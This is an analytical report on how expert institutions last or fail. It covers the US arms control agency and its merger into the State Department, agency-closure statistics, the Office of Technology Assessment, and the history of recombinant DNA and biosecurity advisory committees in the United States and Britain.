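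Aviation safety is a stronger counterexample. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. The government then set up a system for crews to report errors without punishment. Ritterson and Casagrande note that by 2017 the accident rate had fallen to about a third of its early-1970s level, although better aircraft must have contributed. People study pilots' mistakes because aeroplanes crash, and public agencies have supported this research for decades because they have the responsibility and the budget to do so.

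A risk can receive little study even when a neighbouring subject attracts wide interest. Governments spend billions of dollars on research into dangerous microbes, and scientists would want to study many of them even if they were harmless. But very little of that money has gone into learning how laboratory accidents happen.

Curiosity may matter mainly because it attracts different kinds of funders. Atmospheric chemists could get money from funders interested in smog, aircraft, weather or other planets, so no single donor's departure could hurt them as badly as MacArthur's hurt arms control. Three fields are too few to separate the effect of curiosity from that of having many funders, but aviation suggests that steady public money can be enough to sustain a field without much curiosity.

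### How expertise can outlast influence

Atmospheric chemistry passes all three tests, though it relied on government agencies for long measurements and on other people to turn its findings into policy. Biosafety research fails the expertise test because it has too few researchers to train a second generation. The people who run laboratories safely are skilled, but they cannot check many of their own rules.

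Arms control physicists have kept their expertise for more than fifty years and have been independent of the government for most of that time. By 1987, more than half the physicists in the top twenty American departments had pledged to refuse work on Reagan's missile defence programme. Arms control physicists were less independent of their donors, who could not dismiss professors but could stop funding their students.

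Their influence has not lasted as well. Toma credits the wider community of nuclear experts with contributing to the Nuclear Security Summits, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The summits ended in 2016, the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and New START expired in February 2026. *Scientists can save nuclear arms control*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, asks whether scientists can step in again.

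Longview Philanthropy is paying for research proposals to keep "on the shelf" so that officials could use them when politics changes. Universities are a reasonable place for this work because a tenured professor can wait through several presidencies. However, the proposals will need updating as weapons change, and the younger researchers who could update them may not be able to wait that long for a permanent post.

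## Civil-service bodies: the US arms control agency and the survival of government agencies

Like a university, a government agency can pay physicists to study how to inspect warheads, but it can also send them to negotiate with Russia. Its career officials usually keep their jobs when a new president takes office. However, the agency depends on politicians who may dislike its purpose and can close it.

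### How often agencies close

Lewis followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent.

The data cover about 6,550 agency-years, one for each calendar year that each agency existed, so the average hazard rate was about 3.8 per cent a year. At that constant rate, about 46 per cent of agencies would last twenty years. Kim's environmental groups in North Carolina closed at about 3 per cent a year, though that sample left out groups that had failed early. These figures do not clearly show that government backing helps organisations last longer.

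These figures depend on how Lewis defines termination. An agency counts as terminated if the government abolished it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even if some of its staff carried on elsewhere. Agencies that were only renamed, or were moved whole into a larger one, do not count. The 59 per cent is therefore the share of agencies that lost their identity, and much less of the work stopped.

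Kaufman's two lists omitted the agencies that opened and closed between 1923 and 1973. Lewis points out that people also tend to forget agencies that have closed. Most people have heard of agencies that still exist, but few remember the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board.

### What a founding law is worth

Congress creates some agencies by statute, while presidents and department heads create others by executive action. Statutory agencies should be harder to close, because closing one normally takes another law. Lewis estimated how much harder with a statistical model in which each circumstance multiplies the hazard rate.

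The coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms of hazard multipliers. In Lewis's first model, the coefficient for a founding statute is −0.73, so the multiplier is e^−0.73, or about 0.48. In any given year, an agency created by statute is about half as likely to close as a similar agency created by executive action. An unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, has a coefficient of 0.52, which multiplies the hazard by 1.68. Unified government, when one party holds both Congress and the White House, has a coefficient of 0.67, which multiplies the hazard by 1.95.

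The coefficients for these effects add, so an agency created by executive action that faces both political conditions has a relative hazard of e^(0.52 + 0.67), or 3.29. A statutory agency under the same conditions has a relative hazard of e^(0.52 + 0.67 − 0.73), or 1.58. The model does not estimate the underlying hazard, so the last column of the table assumes 3 per cent for the first row as an illustration.

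| How the agency began | Political conditions | Relative hazard | Chance of closing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | Friendly president, divided government | 1.00 | 3.0 per cent |
| Statute | Friendly president, divided government | 0.48 | 1.4 per cent |
| Executive action | Unfriendly president, unified government | 3.29 | 9.9 per cent |
| Statute | Unfriendly president, unified government | 1.58 | 4.8 per cent |

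A statute halves an agency's risk of closure whether political conditions are good or bad, but a statutory agency with powerful opponents is still more likely to close than a non-statutory agency with political support. The statute's effect may also be smaller than it looks, because Congress probably passes laws for the agencies it cares about most and would have defended some of them anyway.

A founding law should protect an agency less in Britain, where the government usually controls Parliament. James, Petrovsky and colleagues found in *The Politics of Agency Death* that heavy media attention made new ministers more likely to close their predecessors' agencies, and that the replacements performed no better. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget had some protection.

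Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 other British public bodies between 1985 and 2008. Unlike Lewis, they found that a change of governing party made no difference to whether a body survived. Bodies that regulate an industry, such as energy or water, lasted longer than others. Greasley and Hanretty had expected this, because investors fund pipes and power stations expecting the rules to stay the same, and abolishing the regulator frightens them. An arms control agency has no such investors and no income of its own.

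### Why Kennedy wanted a separate agency

President Eisenhower had made a White House adviser, Harold Stassen, responsible for disarmament, and Stassen clashed repeatedly with the secretary of state. When Kennedy took office, the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles and the arms race was well under way. In September 1961 Kennedy signed the law that created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA).

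Thomas Graham, the agency's chief lawyer for many years, explained its design to a Senate subcommittee. Graham (2008) said in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* that John McCloy, the law's sponsor in the administration, thought the subject too important to be "buried in the State Department". The department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries, so if an official wants to press Pakistan about its nuclear programme, the office that handles relations with Pakistan will usually object and usually win. The agency's director could take such a dispute to the president.

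The Pentagon was the other likely opponent. John Holum, the agency's last director, argues that the armed forces have a strong bias against any limit on American weapons. Because ACDA took part in the debate independently, it could argue that a treaty removing an enemy's missiles might do more for security than building more American ones (Holum, in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*).

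### The agency's record

This arrangement had its clearest success in the 1960s. The State Department wanted to set up a nuclear force that the NATO allies would run jointly. ACDA wanted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and, according to Graham, was almost alone in the government in arguing for one. It then led the American side in the Geneva negotiations. President Johnson ordered officials to complete the Non-Proliferation Treaty over the objections of major allies, and the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* credits the agency's persistence with making that possible.

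An ACDA director, Gerard Smith, later negotiated the ABM Treaty and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. In 1993, the agency was the first part of the government, and for a long time the only one, to argue for extending a moratorium on nuclear tests.

Much of this history comes from people who worked at the agency or admired its purpose, but one of the agency's more critical reviewers supports part of their account. In *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992), the Stimson Center, a Washington policy institute, called ACDA a "shadow of its former self". It still doubted that governments would have been about to sign the global Chemical Weapons Convention without the agency's prodding and technical knowledge.

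ACDA's success also provoked opposition. After Senator Henry Jackson attacked the 1972 missile agreements, the Nixon White House cut ACDA's budget by 30 per cent and reduced the agency to a research and support office. A new director, Fred Iklé, rebuilt it within a few years. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency's directors under Reagan were as likely to oppose arms control as to support it.

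The agency's access to the president was very valuable only when the president wanted its advice. But its separate structure kept the staff together through bad years, so a later director could use them again.

### How the White House traded the agency for a treaty

By 1992 the most influential advisers on arms control and most of the ambassadors who negotiated treaties worked in the State Department. In 1993 the Clinton administration considered merging the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) into the State Department, but only the State Department favoured the merger. The Energy Department and the civilian leadership of the Pentagon wanted to keep and strengthen ACDA, and the remaining agencies did not object.

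The 1994 elections gave Republicans control of Congress. Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the agency and its mission "Cold War relics" (Holum, in *Looking Back*) and tried to merge the agency into the State Department, along with the agencies for foreign aid and overseas information. Holum fended off the merger in 1995 with help from the president and vice president.

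Helms then gained much more leverage. The United States wanted to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention by early 1997, because countries that joined at the start would have the most influence over its inspection system. Ratification needed the Senate's consent, which Helms's committee could hold up. In December 1996 the White House told Holum that ACDA could no longer be independent.

Holum asked senior colleagues whether to "negotiate or fight", and they all said negotiate. The agency had few allies left. All four of its assistant directors were gone by early 1997, and Helms could block any replacements. Two secretaries of state in a row had also wanted the merger, so the administration found ACDA's independence easy to give up. This was one of the concessions it made to get the chemical weapons ban ratified, a treaty ACDA had spent years working on.

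By Lewis's measures, the agency should have been fairly safe. It was founded by statute, the president was from the same party as Kennedy, and government was divided. Lewis's data end fifteen months before ACDA closed, so the agency would appear in them as a survivor. The model has no variable for a committee chairman who can withhold something the president wants more than he wants to keep the agency.

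The negotiators won good terms on paper. A new under secretary for arms control in the State Department would attend every National Security Council meeting on the subject and could disagree there with the secretary of state. The under secretary could also write to the president, and the secretary of state could add comments but had to forward the letter.

State Department officials found this idea shocking. Holum settled it with Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, on the drive to and from a White House meeting where they turned out to disagree with each other. On the way back, Albright said this had "worked well" and accepted the plan. In June 1998 Clinton put the main terms into a presidential directive, because ACDA's officials wanted those terms to bind future administrations.

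ACDA closed on 1 April 1999, when the merger took effect. The day before, Holum told reporters that the merger might be a result of the agency's success, since arms control had become more central to foreign policy (USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1999)).

### What happened to the work after 1999

The president who had agreed to the new arrangement left office only twenty months after it began. In 2001 George W. Bush appointed John Bolton as under secretary. According to Holum, Bolton openly disdained formal arms control, worked mostly with officials who shared his view and neglected the other offices. The State Department then reorganised the work repeatedly. The sequence below follows the accounts of Holum and of Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association (Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*).

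| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Clinton | ACDA's staff and functions move into State Department bureaus for arms control, nonproliferation and verification |
| 2005 | George W. Bush | The arms control and nonproliferation bureaus merge |
| 2010 | Obama | The verification bureau takes back arms control work from the merged bureau |
| 2025 | Trump | The two remaining bureaus merge under one assistant secretary |

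The 2005 merger was supposed to improve efficiency, but four years later Congress's auditors at GAO found that the State Department could not show that the merger had met all its objectives. The 2010 change put the officials who negotiate treaties and those who check compliance under one assistant secretary. Compliance officials should be willing to say that nobody could verify a treaty, but that objection is less likely to reach anyone senior when their boss also oversees the negotiators who want to finish it. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator with long experience of arms control, opposed the combination at the time.

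In *Organizing for Arms Control* (2013), Leon Ratz of Harvard used interviews and case studies to assess the merger and concluded that it had weakened both analysis and decision-making. The top arms control official could no longer realistically tell the president anything that contradicted the secretary of state, and the State Department was struggling to recruit and keep technical experts. Ratz recommended bringing back an independent agency.

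Holum agreed, and wrote that the reorganisation, for which he once had "high hopes", had failed. One reason was how the State Department promotes people. Its Foreign Service officers are generalists who change posts about every three years, and those who stay in arms control long enough to master it often see their careers stall. Civil service scientists stay longer, but the department tends to use them to write talking points for the generalists. Holum thought it was easier to teach a scientist to negotiate than to teach a diplomat the details of weapons treaties in three years.

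The department's own inspectors had raised the opposite concern about staffing. In its *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control*, the State Department OIG (2004) noted that only two Foreign Service officers held posts at the bureau in Washington, and called for a better balance. The request was reasonable, since a bureau without career diplomats has little influence in a department that they run, but each post given to a generalist left one fewer for a specialist.

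Holum's main example of a lost argument is the deal on civilian nuclear cooperation that the Bush administration negotiated with India between 2005 and 2007. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The department's nonproliferation experts warned that the deal would make the treaty look like a weapon to use only against America's adversaries. They lost the argument inside the department and had no way to take it to the president. Holum admits the deal would almost certainly have gone through anyway, but thinks a stronger dissent could have won conditions, such as a promise by India to give up its nuclear weapons eventually. India seems unlikely to have agreed to that.

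### The merger and layoffs of 2025

In April 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced a plan to cut the State Department's bureaus and offices from 734 to 602 and its staff in the United States by 15 per cent. On 11 July the department dismissed more than 1,100 civil servants and nearly 250 Foreign Service officers.

Mark Goodman, a scientist who had retired that February after thirty years in nuclear policy, described some of the losses in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025). The department eliminated the office that handled disarmament talks at the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. It also closed an office that had led efforts to contain the nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea. Goodman was most worried about younger officials, who had learned the work from older specialists and would have taught the next group.

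A founding law can preserve an office without protecting its staff. A chemical and biological weapons specialist laid off from another office that day wrote anonymously in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that the office stayed on the organisation chart because Congress had established it by statute, but that the layoffs removed virtually all of its working-level federal posts. An office like this would count as surviving in Lewis's data.

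The anonymous official and Goodman both had reason to be angry, and neither says how many arms control staff left in total. But their accounts agree with Ian Fleming Zhou's more general assessment in the Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026). Zhou argues that the United States has lost its trained people, its working routines and the professional relationships that a government needs before talks begin. The same December issue reported that China, Russia and the United States would discuss nuclear risk reduction (Arms Control Association), so the government may need these people soon.

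### The case for closing the agency

Some of the best arguments against a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) come from people who valued its work. The Stimson Center wrote in 1992 that expertise had spread widely through the government over the previous decade. ACDA still knew more than other departments about chemical disarmament, nuclear nonproliferation and multilateral diplomacy, but had lost its advantage in other areas. The Center did not conclude that the government could safely abolish ACDA, because other departments had poor records on nonproliferation and on carrying out treaties.

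John Tierney, who had worked at the agency for twelve years, wanted it closed. In *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Tierney (1995) argued that it makes no sense to pay an agency to advocate one solution to every security problem. Tierney noted that the Reagan and first Bush administrations had made major treaties while putting military strength first, and that these treaties would take decades to carry out. Tierney thought too little was left to negotiate to justify spending $61.2 million a year on the agency. Tierney would have given the negotiations to the State Department, the dismantling of weapons to the Pentagon and the technical questions to the Energy Department.

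Tierney was right that presidents can make large agreements without relying much on ACDA. But the prediction that little remained to negotiate was wrong, since governments completed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the next year. An earlier Heritage Foundation paper, *The State Department and Arms Control*, took nearly the opposite view of ACDA. It proposed moving some of the State Department's arms control work into the agency to reduce the department's influence on technical questions.

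New START supports the merger better than any earlier written argument does. The State Department negotiated the treaty in 2009 and 2010 without an independent agency, under Rose Gottemoeller, an experienced specialist appointed by President Obama. A president who wanted an agreement could still find enough skilled people ten years after ACDA closed. But many of them had presumably learned the work before the merger, so the treaty is weak evidence of whether the department could train their successors.

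Schwartz and Wier (2025), two former State Department officials, defended much of the 2025 plan in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*. They argued that Russia and China did not want serious negotiations, and that this mattered more than whether one assistant secretary or two ran the American side. The line between the old bureaus was hard to justify, since both worked on biological weapons. Schwartz and Wier also expected an under secretary who controlled military aid and counterterrorism programmes to have more to offer foreign governments, and so more influence inside the department. Three weeks before the layoffs, they warned that funding and staff would matter far more than the merger.

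Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary, told senators in March 2026 that the merger was "long overdue" because the two bureaus had often been at odds. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) listed what the combined bureau had done in about six months. It had brought one civilian nuclear cooperation agreement into force and finished negotiating five more. Officials had sent over 100 diplomatic protests to stop shipments of missile technology, and visa denials to protect sensitive technology had more than doubled in 2025.

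Stopping missile parts is useful, but most of the list concerns exports and nuclear trade rather than limits on weapons, and New START had expired the month before. DiNanno now oversees five bureaus with a combined budget of $9.1 billion, whose responsibilities also include countering drug trafficking, terrorism and the malicious use of AI. An under secretary with these duties has less time for arms control than a director who had no other job.

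### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress also closed one of its own expert bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972 to explain scientific and technical questions to its members. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans supervised the office, outside experts reviewed its drafts, and its staff produced more than 700 reports.

The office could contradict powerful people. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, on Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Carter concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to base national policy on. The Pentagon's missile defence programme asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused.

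The office closed in 1995, during the same Republican drive to shrink government that threatened ACDA. The new majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending too, and the office, which cost about $22 million a year, was an easy target. Critics complained that its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work, but hardly anyone argued that the analysis was bad. The busy legislators who read its reports could get by without them, and no group of voters would notice if it closed.

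Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so the office still exists in statute without any staff. GAO began doing some technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science team in 2019, but by then most of the original analysts had long since moved on, and new people had to learn the work.

### Agencies with more than one purpose

ACDA and the Office of Technology Assessment each had a single, narrow function. NASA and NOAA, whose scientists have measured ozone for decades, also launch spacecraft and forecast storms, so a president who disliked ozone research would find it very hard to abolish NASA or NOAA over it. The drawback is that an official can quietly end a small programme inside a large agency, for example by cutting a ground station for measuring ozone from the budget. Closing ACDA took a public fight of several years.

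The United States has never had a separate biosafety agency, so its history cannot show whether one would have lasted. The main biosafety rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which also funds much of the research they govern.

### Expertise, independence and influence

ACDA kept its expertise for more than thirty years, despite losses in its last decade. At the time of the merger, an official credited the agency with training several generations of specialists, many of whom had moved to the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence services (remarks published by the Acronym Institute). This helped the government, but the more experts ACDA trained for other departments, the easier it became to argue that the agency was unnecessary. The State Department has not yet shown that it can replace those specialists as they retire, and the 2025 layoffs made replacing them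 harder.

The agency's independence was real but uneven. It contradicted the State Department over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s and won. Nixon later punished it and Reagan appointed directors who doubted its purpose, but a generation after the treaty dispute it was still arguing alone for the test moratorium. A career official can disagree with another department, but hardly ever with a president who chooses the director and proposes the budget. The merger made it harder to disagree even with another department, because arms control officials now work for the State Department, which they most often need to contradict.

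At its best, the US arms control agency had more influence than a protest movement or a scientists' association can have. Its officials drafted treaty texts, negotiated with the Soviets and could take a dissent to the president. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the strongest example, because the agency pursued it against the wishes of a larger department and it has now been in force for 56 years, longer than the 37 years the agency existed.

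## Expert advisory committees: the oversight of genetic engineering

An expert advisory committee can only give advice, whereas the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could draft a treaty and send its own officials to negotiate it. Committee members, mostly university scientists, keep their jobs and meet a few times a year. Officials appoint them, set their questions and decide whether to follow their advice, so a committee has only as much authority as its host agency gives it. NIH gave its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) more than most. For about twenty years, scientists with NIH funding could not do certain experiments until the committee had considered them.

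### Cheap to create and easy to let lapse

The charter of the RAC's successor, in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, puts the committee's yearly cost at $205,134 for members' pay and travel and $234,133 for staff. The arms control agency cost $61.2 million a year near its end. An agency that wants outside advice, or only wants to appear to seek it, can run a committee for less than the cost of many research grants.

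As host, NIH also controlled NExTRAC's meetings. An NIH employee had to approve every meeting and agenda, and could adjourn a meeting, so the committee would have needed NIH's permission to discuss anything awkward. Officials could also close the committee by doing nothing, because its charter expired after two years unless NIH renewed it.

The US health department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025, according to *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. That is 27 per cent in one year, compared with an average of 3.8 per cent a year for the agencies in Lewis's data, which exclude advisory bodies. The comparison is rough, because 2025 was an exceptional year and most of the committees that closed at NIH reviewed grant applications. The White House called the committees it closed across the government "redundant, unnecessary,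 or ineffective", according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). Some probably were, since committees are so easy to create that a government can end up with too many.

A founding law gives a committee some protection. The physics institute AIP reported that the National Science Foundation closed 12 committees in April 2025 but kept five that the law requires. But such a law may not protect a committee's members. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members of the foundation's board, which Congress had created in 1950, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

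### From the moratorium letter to Asilomar

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Other scientists were alarmed, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 researchers found a much easier way to join genes from different species, so any competent laboratory could soon do similar work.

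Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked NIH to appoint a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. NIH created the RAC that October, four months before the Asilomar meeting.

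About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. Nobody knew how dangerous genetic engineering experiments were. The participants agreed that precautions should become stricter as the estimated danger rose, and that laboratories should have safeguards beyond sealed rooms and cabinets, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The organisers kept biological weapons, which a 1972 convention had banned, and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. This made it possible to reach agreement in four days, but it also led the meeting to see the danger narrowly, as accidents in laboratories run by well-meaning people. The participants also had a strong interest in agreeing quickly, because the moratorium was holding up their own research. Even so, scientists rarely stop promising work before anyone has been hurt, and as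 far as anyone knows, these scientists kept to the moratorium.

### How the guidelines worked

The RAC held its first meeting the day after Asilomar ended, and NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They sorted laboratories into four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good safety practices, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets. A second scale graded how thoroughly the bacteria had been weakened. Researchers could trade one kind of protection for the other. To copy random pieces of primate DNA, for example, they could work in a P4 laboratory with a weakened strain or in a P3 laboratory with an even weaker one. The guidelines banned a few experiments, including any release of altered organisms into the environment.

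NIH had no legal power to regulate laboratories, but it could attach conditions to its grants. A university that took NIH money for genetic engineering research had to apply the NIH guidelines to all such research, whoever paid for it. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules. A company with no NIH money could ignore the guidelines. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have covered industry, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. NIH instead offered companies a voluntary scheme, which many joined, partly because they feared lawsuits and new laws.

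The RAC could not read every proposal in the country, so each university had to set up an institutional biosafety committee. The committee checks the planned experiment, the laboratory and the staff's training, sets the containment level, and reports serious accidents to NIH. It must have at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution. Minutes from the April 2026 meeting of the committee for NIH's main campus list ten members present, including clinicians, molecular biologists and two unaffiliated members (NIH (2026)). Local reviewers know the building and the people, but they are assessing colleagues who may later review their own proposals.

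NIH's main penalty was withdrawing funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his funding. But cutting off a whole university would have stopped much harmless research, so that threat was hard to believe in ordinary cases.

### Cambridge decides for itself

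The RAC's first members were nearly all scientists, and their guidelines did not give people living near laboratories a say. In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in a building with a long-standing ant problem. Some Harvard biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge and an old opponent of the university, called public hearings. In July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, which it later extended.

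The council gave the question to a board of residents that included a nurse, an engineer and a businessman, but no molecular biologist. They spent months questioning scientists from both sides. In January 1977 they concluded that the research could go ahead with somewhat stricter precautions than NIH required. The city turned their advice into an ordinance, the first in the United States on this kind of research, and applied it to every laboratory in Cambridge, regardless of who funded the work.

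Many scientists had feared that a lay board would panic and ban their work. Its members reached much the same conclusion as the experts, and they closed the gap in coverage that Congress had left. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so local regulation didn't drive the industry away. Other towns might not have done as well, because Cambridge had critics of the research on its own university faculties, and a town without them would have found it harder to hear the case against it.

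### How the committee relaxed its rules

Scientists soon began to think the danger was smaller than they had feared. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic pathogen. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then put DNA from a mouse virus into that strain and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH eased the guidelines repeatedly from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

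In 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary responsible for NIH, enlarged the committee to 25 members and gave about a third of the seats to people from fields such as law, ethics and public health. After that, the committee did not always do what leading biologists wanted. In 1981 two well-known scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee at first supported the idea, but decided in 1982 to keep the guidelines compulsory.

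The RAC was less well equipped to oversee experiments outside the laboratory. It had few ecologists and was used to thinking about bacteria that could not survive outdoors. In 1983 it approved a plan to spray potato plants with bacteria that were altered to prevent frost damage and had to survive outdoors to be useful. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and a federal court stopped the test because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Other agencies then took over regulating such releases.

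### Gene therapy and the end of the RAC

With little left to decide about laboratory experiments, the RAC turned to gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into a patient's cells. It reviewed the first approved treatment, which began in 1990 on a four-year-old girl with an immune disorder. Researchers had to defend their plans before the committee in public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to approve the trials, but it reviewed the plans in private.

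In 1996 Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, proposed abolishing the RAC because its work duplicated the FDA's. After the public objected, NIH kept the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 and took away its power to approve trials. The committee could still discuss unusual proposals.

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disease, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had discussed the trial in 1995 and persuaded the researchers to inject the virus carrying the gene into a vein in the arm or leg. The FDA later had them return to their original plan of injecting it straight into the liver's blood supply, but nobody told the RAC, which was being reorganised. NIH rules required researchers to report serious adverse events promptly, but after the death NIH found that those using this kind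 of virus had done so for only 39 of 691. A different injection might not have saved Gelsinger, but the late or missing reports were clearly a failure of oversight.

The RAC continued for another twenty years, reviewing fewer trials as gene therapy became more common. In 2019 NIH replaced it with NExTRAC, a committee for new biotechnologies in general that had no power over individual experiments. The health department ended NExTRAC in June 2025 to save money, according to Abrams. Its members had spent two years on a plan to involve the public in medical research and presented it at their last meeting, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

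### Success, capture or neglect?

The RAC started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence came in, which is how people usually say regulation should work. Recombinant DNA research produced insulin and many other medicines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill from it in the way scientists feared in 1974. But if the danger was as small as later evidence suggested, there would have been few illnesses even without the RAC, so its safety record is weak evidence of how it would have handled a really dangerous technique.

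In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that biologists and their allies defined the danger narrowly and then showed that it was small. Some participants at Falmouth complained that the published summary concentrated on epidemics and neglected their worry that the bacteria might transfer new genes to hardier strains. NIH was also the main funder of the research it oversaw, and many RAC members depended on NIH grants. Still, a captured committee would be unlikely to have kept compulsory rules in 1982, when eminent biologists were offering it a respectable way to drop them. Whatever their motives, the biologists also seem to have been right about the risk, since the relaxed rules have held up for more than forty years.

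Neglect best explains the committee's last two decades. NIH had good reason to leave routine gene therapy trials to the FDA, but it did not give the RAC's experts a larger job in laboratory safety. The guidelines kept to the question of 1974, whether a scientist had altered or synthesised genetic material. They would not apply if a laboratory made a virus more dangerous by passing it through one animal after another, without genetic engineering. NIH did not propose extending the guidelines to natural disease-causing organisms until August 2026, fifty years after it first issued them, which is an example of Hale's institutional lag.

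### The British alternative

Britain also began with an advisory committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which the government set up in December 1976. Its members included trade unionists and representatives of the public as well as scientists. However, Britain already had a general safety law, passed in 1974, and an inspectorate to enforce it, the Health and Safety Executive. From 1978, regulations under that law required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify both the Executive and the advisory group. In 1984 a new committee attached to the Executive replaced the group.

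The British group also tried to make its judgements less arbitrary. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed estimating three chances: that the organism would get into a person, that the new gene would work there, and that the gene's product would do harm. Multiplying them gives a rough measure of the risk, so if each chance were one in a thousand, the estimated risk would be one in a billion. The estimates were often little better than guesses, but a laboratory could see which estimate put its experiment in a higher category and change the experiment to lower it.

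| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Institutions with NIH funding; companies could volunteer | Universities and companies, from 1978 |
| Enforcement | Loss of grants | Inspection, orders to stop work, prosecution |
| Continuity of the committee | RAC from 1974 to 2019; successor closed in 2025 | Advisory group from 1976 to 1984, then a committee attached to the regulator |
| Continuity of the rules | Guidelines in force since 1976 as a condition of funding | Legal duties since 1978, revised several times |

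The American column leaves out a later law that binds everyone who holds certain listed organisms, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. Even so, Britain regulates more kinds of work by law, and its inspectors can continue their work without an advisory committee.

Legal force has not always brought results. After a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox in 1978, the Executive prosecuted the university and lost. It had more success in 2001, when a court fined Imperial College over poor precautions in work on a hybrid of two viruses. Britain also had a funder that oversaw work it paid for. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey that the agriculture department both licensed and helped to fund. An official review recommended separating the two roles, and the Executive took over the inspections, whereas NIH has kept both of its roles.

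### The biosecurity board

In 2004 the US government created a second committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to advise on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 the board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. It changed its mind three months later after seeing revised papers, though the vote on the more disputed paper was 12 to 6. NIH had funded the work, but the board saw it only when the papers were ready to publish, after the virus had been made.

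In July 2014, during a run of laboratory accidents, NIH dismissed 11 of the board's 23 members by email (Begley and Morgan, 2014). Two of them said they had no warning. Many had served since the board began, so NIH had reason to want new members, but it lost nearly half the board, including many of its most experienced advisers, when it needed their advice. That October the government paused funding for some risky virus experiments and asked the depleted board how to judge them. The board's 2016 recommendations led to a new review system, which examined only a handful of projects in its first five years.

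According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board should meet about three times a year. The page lists 28 meetings since 2005, but only five since May 2017. The pandemic explains one gap, because members had to work on COVID-19 (NIH's *NSABB Meeting Minutes*, 2022). But the board also hadn't met for more than two and a half years before January 2020, and the page lists no meeting after November 2024.

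Congress made the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity a legal requirement in December 2022. The law, as given in PolicyRisk's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, requires the health secretary to establish the board and lists the subjects it should advise on, but sets no minimum number of voting members or meetings. NIH's page names five voting members out of a possible 25. A government could comply with the law by leaving the board as it is, without receiving any advice from it. The board's latest task was to find ways to limit the misuse of computer models, including AI, that could help design a dangerous organism.

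### The 2025 order and its aftermath

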